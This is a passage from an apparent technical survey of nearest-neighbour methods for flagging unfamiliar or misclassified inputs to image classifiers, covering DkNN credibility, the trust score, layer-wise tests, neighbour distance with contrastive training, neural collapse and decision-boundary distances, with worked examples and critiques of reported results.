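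*PCNN* tests a way of reducing this problem. The method finds the nearest training images in each of an image classifier's most probable classes. A second model compares the input with these images, and its scores adjust the classifier's confidence in each class. This improved accuracy on photographs of birds, cars and dogs that are hard to tell apart. In a human study, participants who saw neighbours from several probable classes relied less on wrong advice from the AI and made more accurate decisions than those who saw neighbours from the top class only. This is consistent with the argument for showing unlike neighbours as well as like ones.

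Studies of this kind need to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and two groups of users see different explanations and accept or reject each prediction. The first group accepts 95% of the correct predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. The second accepts 85% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. Both groups make the right decision 78% of the time, but the second catches five times as many of the model's errors. If a missed error does much more harm than a needless check, the second group's explanations are far better.

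Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test because none of the model's classes is correct. Stoica and colleagues expect like and unlike neighbours to help users distinguish a new kind of object from an unusual example of a known one. Their evidence is a few case studies, such as the 8 that the network misclassified as a 3, and they have not yet tested the idea with users.

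## Scoring an input by whether its neighbours agree

A person can read the neighbours of a few dozen inputs, but a classifier in use may receive millions, so a practical warning has to be a score computed automatically. The simplest is neighbour agreement (some papers call it homogeneity), the share of an input's neighbours that carry the same label. But agreement of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because the neighbours of ordinary inputs often have mixed labels in early layers. Papernot and McDaniel therefore compare each input's neighbours with those of ordinary held-out examples.

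### Counting disagreement at every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) uses a trained network without changing its weights. It requires the representation of every training example at every layer, and a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. For each calibration example, the method finds the k nearest training examples at each layer and counts how many of them have a different label. This count is the example's nonconformity.

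For a new input x, the method goes through four steps.

1. It finds the k nearest training examples at each layer, using cosine similarity and a hashing index.
2. For every class j, it counts the neighbours that do not have label j and adds up the counts over the layers: α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours whose label is not j)
3. It turns each count into an empirical p-value, the share of calibration examples whose own count is at least as high: p_j(x) = (number of calibration counts ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration examples)
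4. It predicts the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction. The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

Credibility measures how well the training data support the predicted label, and confidence measures how poorly they support the next best one. The prediction comes from the neighbours, so it can differ from the network's own.

Training examples would make a bad calibration set. Each would be its own nearest neighbour, and the network has already fitted its label, so its count of disagreeing neighbours would be too low. Ordinary new inputs would then look nonconforming by comparison.

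### Three inputs and twenty calibration examples

Suppose a network has three layers and three classes (A, B and C), and k is 5, so every input has 15 neighbours in all. The calibration set has 20 examples. Twelve of them have a count of 0, three have 1, two have 2, and the last three have 4, 6 and 9. Three new inputs get the following scores.

| Labels of the 15 neighbours | Counts for A, B, C | p-values for A, B, C | Confidence | Credibility |
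|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 A | 0, 15, 15 | 1.00, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 14 A, 1 B | 1, 14, 15 | 0.40, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 A, 5 B, 4 C | 9, 10, 11 | 0.05, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

A single B among the neighbours lowers the credibility from 1.00 to 0.40, because only eight of the 20 calibration examples have any disagreement among their neighbours. Credibility is a rank among ordinary examples, so 0.40 does not mean the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. Predictions with 14 of 15 neighbours in favour may be right nearly every time.

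The confidence is 1 even for the third input, whose neighbours are split three ways, because its second-best label, B, has a count of 10, which is higher than any calibration count. In this example the confidence cannot fall below 0.95, because the second-best label has at most seven of the 15 neighbours and so a count of at least 8, which only one calibration example reaches. This may explain why Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs. Credibility is the more useful warning because confidence is rarely low.

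Two labels can also tie. If the neighbours split into eight As and seven Bs, 7 neighbours disagree with A and 8 disagree with B, but both p-values are 0.05 even though A has more support. Papernot and McDaniel say that ties are rare in practice. Choosing the label with fewer disagreeing neighbours resolves most of them.

### What the calibration set guarantees

The comparison with calibration examples comes from conformal prediction, which turns almost any nonconformity score into p-values with a known error rate. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it may fail if the calibration photographs came from last year's camera and the new one comes from this year's.

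If ordinary inputs are exchangeable with the 20 calibration examples, rejecting every input with a credibility below 5% rejects at most 4.8% of ordinary inputs. A credibility below 5% means that no calibration count is as high as the input's. Among the 20 calibration examples and one new ordinary input, each is equally likely to have the highest count for its true label. The new input's count therefore exceeds all the others with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, and less if ties can occur.

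For 750 calibration examples, the same argument gives a limit of 38/751, or 5.06%. The small excess over 5% disappears if we add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, as more recent methods usually do.

The argument uses the count for the true label, which is unknown for a new input. It still holds because credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it can't be lower than the true label's. The 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if the input is scored by the p-value of the network's own predicted label. When the network is wrong, that label may have a much lower p-value than the true one, and the rule may reject more than 5% of ordinary inputs. Calibrating with predicted labels instead of true ones restores the limit.

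The 5% is an average over many possible calibration sets, as *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) explains for conformal p-values in general, so the rate for any one set can be higher. With 20 calibration examples and no ties, about one set in eight would give a cut-off that rejects more than 10% of ordinary inputs. With 750 examples, the rate usually stays within about a percentage point of 5%. A cut-off that rejects fewer inputs can keep the rate below 5% with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

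It is also an average over classes. If one class makes up 3% of the inputs, the rule could reject every example of it and still reject fewer than 5% of inputs overall.

The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration set. A score drawn at random for each input would also meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. The share that credibility catches depends on where the network places those inputs, and it has to be measured experimentally.

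### Credibility on letters, photographs and rotated digits

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign. They chose k = 75 by grid search, and held out 750 test images for calibration on each digit task and 850 on the traffic signs. Replacing the networks' predictions with DkNN's hardly affected accuracy, which fell by 0.1 percentage points on handwritten digits and rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

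They then gave the two digit networks unfamiliar images, either from another dataset or made by rotating the test images by 45 degrees.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated handwritten digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
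| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction puts DkNN's credibility on such inputs "below 10%", compared with 20% to 50% for the network itself. Those figures hold for the handwritten digits, but both are higher for the house numbers.

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, but the two numbers are on different scales. Credibility is a rank among ordinary examples, so a value of 15% means that the input conforms no better than the worst 15% of them. Softmax confidence is not a rank, and it was mostly above 80% on ordinary test images, so a confidence of 52% is already unusual. If only 4% of ordinary house numbers got a confidence of 52% or less, it would rank at 4%, a stronger warning than a credibility of 15%. A fair comparison would rank both scores against the same calibration set, or report AUROC for both.

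We can estimate credibility's AUROC from its means. An input's credibility is the share of calibration examples that conform no better than it does, so 1 minus the credibility is the share that conform better. Averaged over the OOD inputs, this is the probability that a random calibration example conforms better than a random OOD input, which is the AUROC if we count ties as failures. The four means therefore give AUROCs of at least about 0.94, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82, which are useful but far from perfect. We can't do the same calculation for the softmax because its mean is not a mean rank.

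The number of OOD inputs rejected at a given cut-off depends on how their credibility is distributed, not only on its mean. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and the mean is 0.15. If every OOD input had a credibility of 0.15, the detector would reject none of them. If 85% had a credibility of 0 and the rest had 1, it would reject 85%. Papernot and Frosst plotted the distributions and found consistently low credibility across the letters and the photographs, so the second case is unlikely. But they used bins of width 0.1, which are too coarse to count the values below 0.05.

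The choice of test images also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because none of them test near-OOD detection. The letters and photographs differ from the training data in both style and content, so they are far-OOD inputs in the usual sense. The rotated images still show digits, so a benchmark that defines OOD inputs by their classes would arguably count them as in-distribution.

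Papernot and McDaniel also compared credibility with accuracy on ordinary test images, reasoning that a good score should match the chance of being right. The softmax at first looked better by this standard. They prefer credibility because its values spread over the whole range on a hard dataset such as the house numbers, while softmax scores are nearly always high. However, some of that spread is automatic, because credibility is a rank among ordinary examples, and ranks spread out when those examples have different counts, even if every prediction is correct.

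### Unanimous neighbours, twenty units away

Neighbours can all agree even when they are very far from the input, as in the first section's example of two Bs 994 units from a query. Credibility does not correct for this. Suppose a layer represents each input by two numbers, and the training data form two tight clusters of many examples each, with class A around (0,0) and class B around (4,0).

An input at (−20,0) is far from everything, but all of its nearest neighbours are As. An ordinary but ambiguous input at (2,0) is halfway between the clusters, and its neighbours are a mix of As and Bs. If all three layers in the earlier example looked like this, the distant input would have 15 A neighbours and a credibility of 1.00. The ambiguous one might have eight As and seven Bs, for a credibility of 0.05.

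No cut-off can correct this, because the distant input already has the highest possible credibility and any cut-off that rejected it would reject every input. The neighbours' distances, about 20 and about 2, rank the two inputs correctly, but the count doesn't use them.

Neighbours agree more often when the classes are better separated. If two clusters each have a radius of 0.1, an input on the line between them can have mixed neighbours only within 0.1 of the midpoint. Papernot and Frosst suggest that this is one reason DkNN works better on a network trained to mix the classes in its hidden layers. Such training may make the clusters spread out and overlap in ambiguous regions, so that neighbours disagree where they should.

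The low scores that DkNN gave to letters and photographs show that most of those images were not like the input at (−20,0). They presumably fell where the classes mix at some layer. Low credibility is a reason to distrust the predicted label, whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. But because an input like the one at (−20,0) can score high, high credibility is no evidence that an input resembles the training data.

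### Comparing distances to the classes

The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced in the same year as DkNN, keeps some information about distance. It divides the distance from the input to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class:

trust score = d(x, nearest class other than the predicted one) / d(x, predicted class)

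The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. A score of 3 means the nearest other class is three times as far away as the predicted one. A score below 1 means another class is closer, which is a warning that the classifier may be wrong.

A single odd training example could distort this ratio, so Jiang and colleagues first remove outliers. Within each class, they measure the distance from each example to its k-th nearest neighbour in that class, then drop a chosen share of the class, starting with the examples that have the largest distances. They use k = 10 and choose the share by cross-validation.

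In the seven-point example from the first section, a lone B sits at (1,1) inside a square of As, with two more Bs to the right. Suppose a classifier labels an input at (1.2, 1) as A. The lone B is only 0.2 away and the nearest A is 1.28 away, so the trust score is 0.16 and the prediction looks wrong. If we remove the most isolated third of the Bs, which is the lone B, the nearest remaining B is 4.9 away and the score rises to 3.8.

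Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high trust score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees. The error in finding the dense part of each class depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which helps when that dimension is much smaller than the number of coordinates in the representation. But where two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and the trust score cannot predict those. The theorem is also of little use for an input that belongs to none of the classes, since no label for it is correct.

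Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trust score could pick out errors on ordinary inputs, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar ones. On five small tabular datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the score identified right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence. With a digit classifier, this advantage shrank as training continued and accuracy rose.

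The trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence on three image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), whichever of three late representations it used. The result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. Outlier removal was skipped on these datasets to save time, but the paper reports that including it did not help.

On the two-cluster example, the trust score does better than counting labels. If we treat each cluster as a single point, the input at (−20,0) is 20 from A and 24 from B, so its score is 1.2. An ordinary A at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, on the side facing B, scores 7, and the midpoint scores 1. The distant input scores about the same as an ambiguous one, and this low score is at least a warning. As an input moves farther away, its score gets closer to 1.

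Nearer inputs can still go undetected. One at (−4,0) is well outside both clusters, but it scores 2, the same as an input a third of the way from A to B. The ratio compares an input's distances to two classes, so it can be the same for an input outside the data as for one between classes. We need the distances themselves to tell these apart.

### Whether checking more layers helps

One reply to the two-cluster example is that DkNN checks every layer, and a strange input's neighbours are unlikely to all agree at every one. Papernot and McDaniel argue that an input starts out in its correct class, so if the network labels it wrongly, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. Comparing neighbours before and after that layer should reveal the change.

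This argument suits inputs that have a correct class, including deliberately altered ones. A photograph of a frog given to a digit classifier has no correct class, so checking several layers helps only if the photograph's neighbours happen to disagree more than an ordinary digit's do in at least one layer.

The layers are not independent checks either, because each one takes its input from the one before. If a layer doubles both coordinates in the two-cluster example, the distant input moves to (−40,0), the clusters move to (0,0) and (8,0), and the neighbours stay the same. A ReLU can be worse, because it turns −20 into 0 and so puts the distant input in the middle of class A. In every later layer, the input is then indistinguishable from an ordinary A, even by its distance from the data.

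Adding up the counts can also hide an unusual count at a single layer. Suppose ordinary inputs have about 40 disagreeing neighbours out of 75 at the first layer, give or take 10, about 15 at the second, give or take 5, and almost none at the third. An input with counts of 40, 15 and 12 is highly unusual at the third layer. But its total of 67 is only about one standard deviation above the average for ordinary inputs, which is about 55 with a standard deviation of about 11 if the layers vary independently.

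Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, avoid this problem by testing each layer separately. They also take into account which labels the disagreeing neighbours have. Let k_i be the number of neighbours with label i at a layer, and π_i the typical share of that label among the neighbours of held-out inputs with the same predicted class. Their test statistic is

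T = Σᵢ k_i log( k_i / (k π_i) )

where labels with no neighbours contribute zero. T is zero if the shares are exactly typical and grows as they move away from that.

Suppose that, at a middle layer, inputs predicted to be cats typically have neighbours that are 70% cats, 25% dogs and 5% trucks. With k = 10, three possible lists of neighbours compare as follows.

| Cats, dogs, trucks | Neighbours that disagree | T |
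|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 7, 0, 3 | 3 | 5.38 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.57 |

DkNN's count scores the first two lists equally and the third best. Under the test of Raghuram and colleagues, three trucks are much more unusual than three dogs. Ten cats are also somewhat unusual, because ordinary cats have mixed neighbours at this layer. The test can therefore flag an input whose neighbours are unanimous at an earlier layer than usual. This partly addresses the two-cluster example, but it stops working at late layers, where ordinary inputs also have unanimous neighbours.

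The method then converts each T into a p-value, the share of held-out inputs with the same predicted class whose T is at least as high. One version combines the p-values from all the layers and pairs of layers using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on layers of the same network are not. Three independent p-values of 0.05 combine to about 0.006, but if all three layers repeat the same evidence, the combined p-value should still be 0.05.

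Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer an alternative for dependent tests. The weakness need not cause extra false alarms, because they set the final cut-off from the scores of ordinary held-out inputs. But it can let repeated evidence from several similar layers outweigh different evidence from a single layer.

They compared their method with DkNN and the trust score on three OOD tasks. The OOD inputs were computer-font letters for a network trained on handwritten digits, and either house numbers or CIFAR-100 images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They added some random noise images to the OOD inputs. Their method beat both others on all three tasks, including the one with CIFAR-100 images, which were the only near-OOD inputs in the comparison.

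A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better still, but it had trained on examples of OOD inputs, though from different classes than those in the test. The neighbour methods had seen only ordinary data. In practice, people seldom have a good sample of the unfamiliar inputs they will meet.

The comparison supports looking at what is normal for each layer and class, but it cannot show how much the separate layers contributed, because the method also differs from DkNN in other ways. The method uses the full set of labels, looks for neighbours in a labelled dataset separate from the network's training data, and chooses k based on the size of that dataset (for example, 37 for 8,000 examples).

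### Where the idea has gone since

Recent work still uses neighbour agreement, but often for purposes other than detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses prediction depth, the measure from the previous section, to rate how hard an example is. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) uses agreement among neighbours as a sign of consistent labels in a face dataset collected from the web. The two-cluster problem matters less in these tasks because the examples usually come from the dataset under study.

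Other methods, including one in *DANCE* (2026), return a set of possible labels rather than one label and a score. For each calibration example, the *DANCE* method records the rank of the closest neighbour that has the true label. With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, it takes the 90th smallest of these ranks. If that rank is 7, the prediction for a new input is the set of all labels among its seven nearest neighbours. For inputs exchangeable with the calibration set, this set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

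A set with several labels is a natural way to express ambiguity, and the midpoint between the two clusters would get both A and B. But the input at (−20,0) would get only A, a fully definite answer. The set always contains the nearest neighbour's label, so this method cannot return an empty set to indicate that no label fits.

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) check many layers, as DkNN does, but don't search for neighbours. They point out that a layer of a modern network can output more than a million numbers, too many for methods based on distance. Their method, MACS, compresses each layer's representations and groups them into clusters. It uses the labels typical of each cluster to estimate class probabilities for the input at every layer, then compares the resulting table of probabilities with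 the table typical of the predicted class.

Capelli and colleagues use a single score to detect ordinary mistakes, OOD inputs and deliberately altered inputs. In tests on VGG16 and a vision transformer, they report better results than existing methods with much less computation.

However, one step of MACS discards distance, as counting labels does, because it describes an input by its degree of membership in each cluster and scales these memberships to add up to 1. Suppose two equally large round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, replace A and B. The input at (−20,0) then belongs to A with a membership indistinguishable from 1, as does an input at the centre of A. MACS can detect such a distant input only if its memberships are unusual at some other layer.

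Other methods combine labels with distances. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) finds the K nearest training examples in every class and calculates the input's similarity to each. It then combines these similarities with the classifier's output to judge whether the prediction is trustworthy. With ten classes and K = 10, it uses 100 similarities, compared with the two distances in the trust score.

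*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) also compares the input with ordinary examples, but uses a distance instead of a count of labels. Using vectors derived from the network, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class. The score is the share of correctly classified validation inputs whose distance is larger. If 30 out of 1,000 such inputs have a larger distance, the score is 0.03.

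The method ranks softmax confidence against the same kind of validation inputs before combining the two scores. This puts them on a common scale, which the comparison between credibility and softmax confidence did not do. Because the method searches only the predicted class, all 100 neighbours carry the predicted label, so only their distance is informative. In the two-cluster example, the input at (−20,0) is about 20 away from its 100th neighbour in class A. If every validation input is closer than that to its own 100th neighbour, the distance score is 0.

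## Scoring an input by its distance to its neighbours

Counting labels can miss an input that is far from all the data. The obvious remedy is to measure how far away the neighbours are instead. Sun and colleagues built a detector that uses only this distance. Its results depend heavily on how the network was trained and on one small step, scaling the features.

### The detector, step by step

The detector uses a trained network unchanged and needs no OOD examples. Before use, it stores the last hidden layer's feature vector for every training image, scaled to length 1. A new input then goes through three steps.

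1. The detector takes the input's features at the same layer and scales them to length 1.
2. It measures the Euclidean distance to every stored example and finds the k-th smallest distance, r_k.
3. It accepts the input if r_k is no larger than a threshold, and flags it otherwise.

The threshold is set using only ordinary inputs, usually at the value of r_k that 95% of them do not exceed. Scaled features lie on a sphere of radius 1, so r_k is between 0 (the same direction) and 2 (opposite directions), and two features at right angles are 1.41 apart.

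### From distance to density

A short formula turns r_k into an estimate of how densely the training data fill the area around an input. If k of the n training examples are within r_k of the input, they make up a share k/n of the data. The patch of sphere they occupy has a size proportional to r_k^(m−1), where m is the number of features. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Dividing the share by the size gives the estimated density:

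p̂(z) = k / (c n r_k^(m−1))

where c is a constant that depends only on m.

With two features, the sphere is a circle and the patch is an arc of length about 2r_k, so c is 2. With 1,000 training examples and k = 10, an input whose tenth neighbour is 0.01 away has an estimated density of 10/(2 × 1,000 × 0.01) = 0.5. A second input, whose tenth neighbour is 0.5 away, has an estimated density of 0.01. Data spread evenly around the circle would have a density of 0.16, so the first input is in a crowded part of the circle and the second is in a sparse one.

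Ranking inputs by distance reverses the order given by estimated density. The density values themselves are of little use when there are many dimensions. With 512 features, a 10% increase in r_k divides the estimate by 1.1^511, or about 10²¹.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. If 10% of inputs on the circle are OOD and these are spread evenly around it, then by Bayes' rule the probability of being in-distribution is 0.9 × 0.5/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.16), or 97%, for the input in the crowded part and 36% for the other.

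The proof makes a similar assumption, that OOD inputs are equally likely to land anywhere outside the dense regions, but a real network may place them close to a familiar class. The theorem is a reason to use this score, but we can't use it to predict how many OOD inputs the score will detect.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main competing method was a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. It models each class's features in the last hidden layer as a normal distribution and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class average. Sun and colleagues tested each class's features for normality, and the features failed the test.

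Both detectors used the same CIFAR-10 networks, with 512 features and k = 50 for the neighbour search. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. "Contrastive" refers to a training method that pulls images of the same class together.

| OOD images | Neighbours, ordinary training | Mahalanobis, ordinary training | Neighbours, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 27.97 | 9.24 | 2.42 | 1.51 |
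| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.50 | 67.73 | 1.78 | 6.09 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.68 | 6.02 | 20.06 | 33.60 |
| Textures | 26.74 | 23.21 | 8.09 | 12.98 |
| Places | 47.84 | 83.50 | 23.02 | 28.41 |
| Mean | 29.15 | 37.94 | 11.07 | 16.52 |

With ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance was better than neighbour distance on three of the five datasets, but worse on average because it did so badly on the other two. Neighbour distance did moderately well on all five. This fits the idea that a method which assumes a shape for the data works well when unfamiliar inputs suit that assumption and fails otherwise. After contrastive training, neighbour distance was better on every dataset except house numbers.

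Neighbour distance also beat the energy score, which is computed from the logits as log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) and had a mean FPR95 of 38.02%. GODIN, which trains the network with a different output layer, came very close to neighbour distance, at 29.82%.

Near-OOD images were much harder. Even with contrastive training, the detector accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images as ordinary, compared with 45.50% for Mahalanobis distance.

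Sun and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor on the contrastive network. This older method compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Its mean FPR95 was 40.06%, nearly four times that of plain distance. Adjusting for local density helps against hubs, but here it seems to have removed much of the useful signal.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the network had 2,048 features and k was 1,000. With ordinary training, neighbour distance had the lowest mean FPR95, at 54.68%, followed by ODIN (another score based on the network's output) at 56.48% and energy at 58.41%. The order was reversed for AUROC, with energy at 0.862, ODIN at 0.854 and neighbour distance at 0.844.

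The low mean FPR95 comes entirely from one of the four datasets. Neighbour distance accepted only 10.90% of texture images, compared with 53.72% for energy. On the other three datasets, of plants and animals, scenes, and places, neighbour distance accepted 68.9% on average and energy 60.0%. Energy would have been the better choice on this network for unfamiliar inputs that look more like photographs of new objects than like patterns.

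Contrastive training changed this, as it did on CIFAR-10. Neighbour distance reached an FPR95 of 38.47% and an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 63.24% and 0.801 for Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues report an 18-point improvement in FPR95 over the best baseline, which is ODIN on the ordinary network. Contrastive training accounts for most of that gap, since neighbour distance on the ordinary network beat ODIN by less than two points.

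The search does not need all 1.28 million training images. With a random 1% of them and k reduced to 10, FPR95 rose only to 39.18% on the contrastive network and fell slightly on the ordinary one. Checking an image took 7.04 milliseconds, compared with about 10.4 for the full search and the same as for softmax confidence.

### Scaling, and the number of neighbours

Without scaling to unit length, the detector hardly works. On the contrastive ImageNet network, scaling improved FPR95 by 61.05%, which means the unscaled version accepted about 99% of the OOD images.

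Feature vectors are scaled to length 1 before distances are measured because ordinary images tend to have longer vectors than out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Take an ordinary image with features of length 10 whose k-th neighbour also has length 10 and lies at an angle of 60 degrees. The distance between them is 10. An OOD image with features of length 5, at 65 degrees to the same neighbour, is only 9.1 away, so it looks more familiar even though its direction matches less well. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.07, so the OOD image is correctly ranked as less familiar.

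However, scaling removes the length of the features, which is useful evidence if OOD images have shorter ones. An OOD image whose features point in the same direction as an ordinary image's gets the same score, however short its features are.

The choice of k mattered less, as long as it suited the number of stored examples. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000. The best was 1,000 for all of ImageNet and 10 for the 1% sample, a little under one in a thousand stored images in both cases. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

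OOD images sometimes produce extremely high values in a few features. Capping these values before the nearest-neighbour search reduced FPR95 on the contrastive network from 38.47% to 26.45%.

### Unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly

A large distance means an input is unlike the stored examples, but the network may still handle it well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with radar images of vehicles. The researchers trained networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, which helped the networks recognise real radar images. They set the distance threshold to flag about 1% of such noisy images.

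With k = 1, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of simulated images of the same kind but without the noise, depending on which of four networks it used. These networks differed only in their random starting weights. The detector flagged 16% to 32% of real radar images, and all the ordinary photographs and pure-noise images. Raising k to 10 or 100 usually changed the result less than switching networks did.

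The networks classified the clean simulated images very accurately. They were less accurate on the real images, which the detector flagged less often. The clean images did differ from the training images, as the detector indicated, but a user who used its flags to predict errors would have trusted the networks less on the images they classified more accurately.

### How training shapes the score

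The supervised contrastive loss is what made the difference in the tables above. It compares each training image i in a batch with all the others:

loss_i = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ]

P is the set of other images with the same label, the z's are features scaled to unit length, and τ is a temperature, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.1. If the batch contains one other image of the same class with a cosine of 0.9 and one image of a different class with a cosine of 0.5, the loss is 0.02. If the image of the different class also has a cosine of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. The network can lower the loss by moving images of the same class closer or by moving images of other classes away. The formula closely resembles the soft nearest neighbour loss, with cosines in place of distances.

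Sun and colleagues credit the improvement to more compact and better separated classes, which they show in a two-dimensional map of the features. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of compactness. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary one, and was also slightly more accurate.

Ordinary training also makes classes compact if it goes on long enough. Papyan and colleagues described the end state in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Each class's features converge towards their average, the class averages spread out until every pair is at the same angle, and the final layer's weights line up with those averages. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from the centre of the data, is −1/(C − 1). The averages are therefore 120 degrees apart with three classes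 and about 96 with ten.

In a complete collapse, every ordinary input would sit on its class average, at distance zero from its neighbours. An unfamiliar input anywhere else would have a distance above zero, which would separate it from every ordinary input. But if the network also moved the unfamiliar input onto a class average, distances at that layer could not distinguish it from an ordinary one. Compact classes therefore help only if training does not also pull unfamiliar inputs into them.

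Ray (2026) argues in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that making each class's features more compact can make out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs harder to detect. He trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without centre loss, which penalises the squared distance between each training image's features and the average for its class. With the penalty, his compactness ratio rose from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but mean AUROC on three OOD datasets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. He suggests that compressing the classes also compresses the space between them, where OOD inputs would otherwise stand out.

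The evidence for this is thin. Each figure comes from a single run. When Ray repeated the version with centre loss using five random seeds, its AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. Two runs of the same method would typically differ by about as much as the two versions did. In another comparison, the paper also describes an increase from 0.9366 to 0.9377 as a decline.

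His detector also differs. It uses a small network, trained on house numbers and noise as examples of OOD images, to combine Mahalanobis distance, the cosine to the nearest class average and the entropy of the softmax output. His second explanation for the drop is that very tight classes make the covariance matrix unstable. That would hurt Mahalanobis distance but not a neighbour search, which doesn't use a covariance matrix.

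The two findings are compatible because they concern different losses and scores. Centre loss only pulls inputs of the same class together, while contrastive loss also pushes different classes apart. Ray reports a 2022 finding by Haas and colleagues that scaling features during training brings on neural collapse early and improves OOD detection, so collapse is not always harmful. But Frosst and colleagues saw unfamiliar images stand out more when they trained a network to mix its classes, and subspace nearest neighbours improved detection by training on fewer features. Settling the question for neighbour distance would require training the same network with and without centre loss, using several seeds, and comparing r_k. For now, the large, repeated gain from contrastive training is much better supported than the harm from centre loss.

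### Distance to the decision boundary

Neighbour distance doesn't use the classifier's decision. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) takes it into account by measuring how far an input is from the boundaries of the other classes. Liu and Qin reasoned that a network's decisions should be more clear-cut for ordinary inputs, so the features of those inputs should lie farther from the boundaries than the features of out-of-distribution inputs.

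At the last hidden layer, the boundary between the predicted class i and another class j is flat, and the distance to it is

D_j = (logit of i − logit of j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. This is the distance to the place where i and j tie. A third class may be winning there, in which case the actual region of class j is farther away, so D_j is a lower bound. It is exact for the nearest boundary, because no other class can overtake i before that point. The detector, fDBD, averages D_j over all the other classes and divides by the input's distance from the average of the training features. A low score counts as a warning.

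The average boundary distance is divided by the input's distance from the centre of the data because features far from the centre tend to be far from the boundaries too. For example, an ordinary input might be 3.5 from the centre with an average boundary distance of 1.75, and an OOD input might be 7 from the centre with an average of 2.5. The OOD input looks safer on the average alone, but division gives scores of 0.50 for the ordinary input and 0.36 for the OOD input, which reverses the order. On ImageNet, dividing raised AUROC from 0.868 to 0.921 for textures and from 0.905 to 0.937 for plants and animals.

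fDBD was slightly better than neighbour distance on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, with a mean FPR95 of 31.09% against 33.66% on four datasets. On ImageNet, it reached 51.19% against 53.97%, with a clearer lead in AUROC (0.893 against 0.850). The means again hide large differences in both directions. fDBD accepted 40.24% of the plants and animals, compared with 59.00% for neighbour distance, but 37.50% of the textures, compared with 11.77%. It also adds almost no computing time, since the network has already calculated the logits.

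The theory behind fDBD is weaker than these results. Liu and Qin model each class as a spherical normal distribution and count everything more than two standard deviations from the class averages as OOD. In 512 dimensions, a typical member of such a class is about 22 standard deviations from its average, so the definition would count practically all ordinary inputs as OOD.

In the same model, all the boundaries pass through the centre of the data. So if an input moves straight outwards from the centre, its distances to the boundaries and to the centre grow by the same factor, and the score does not change. fDBD would therefore miss an input that is unusual only because it is very far out in a familiar direction.

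### Distance to examples of other classes

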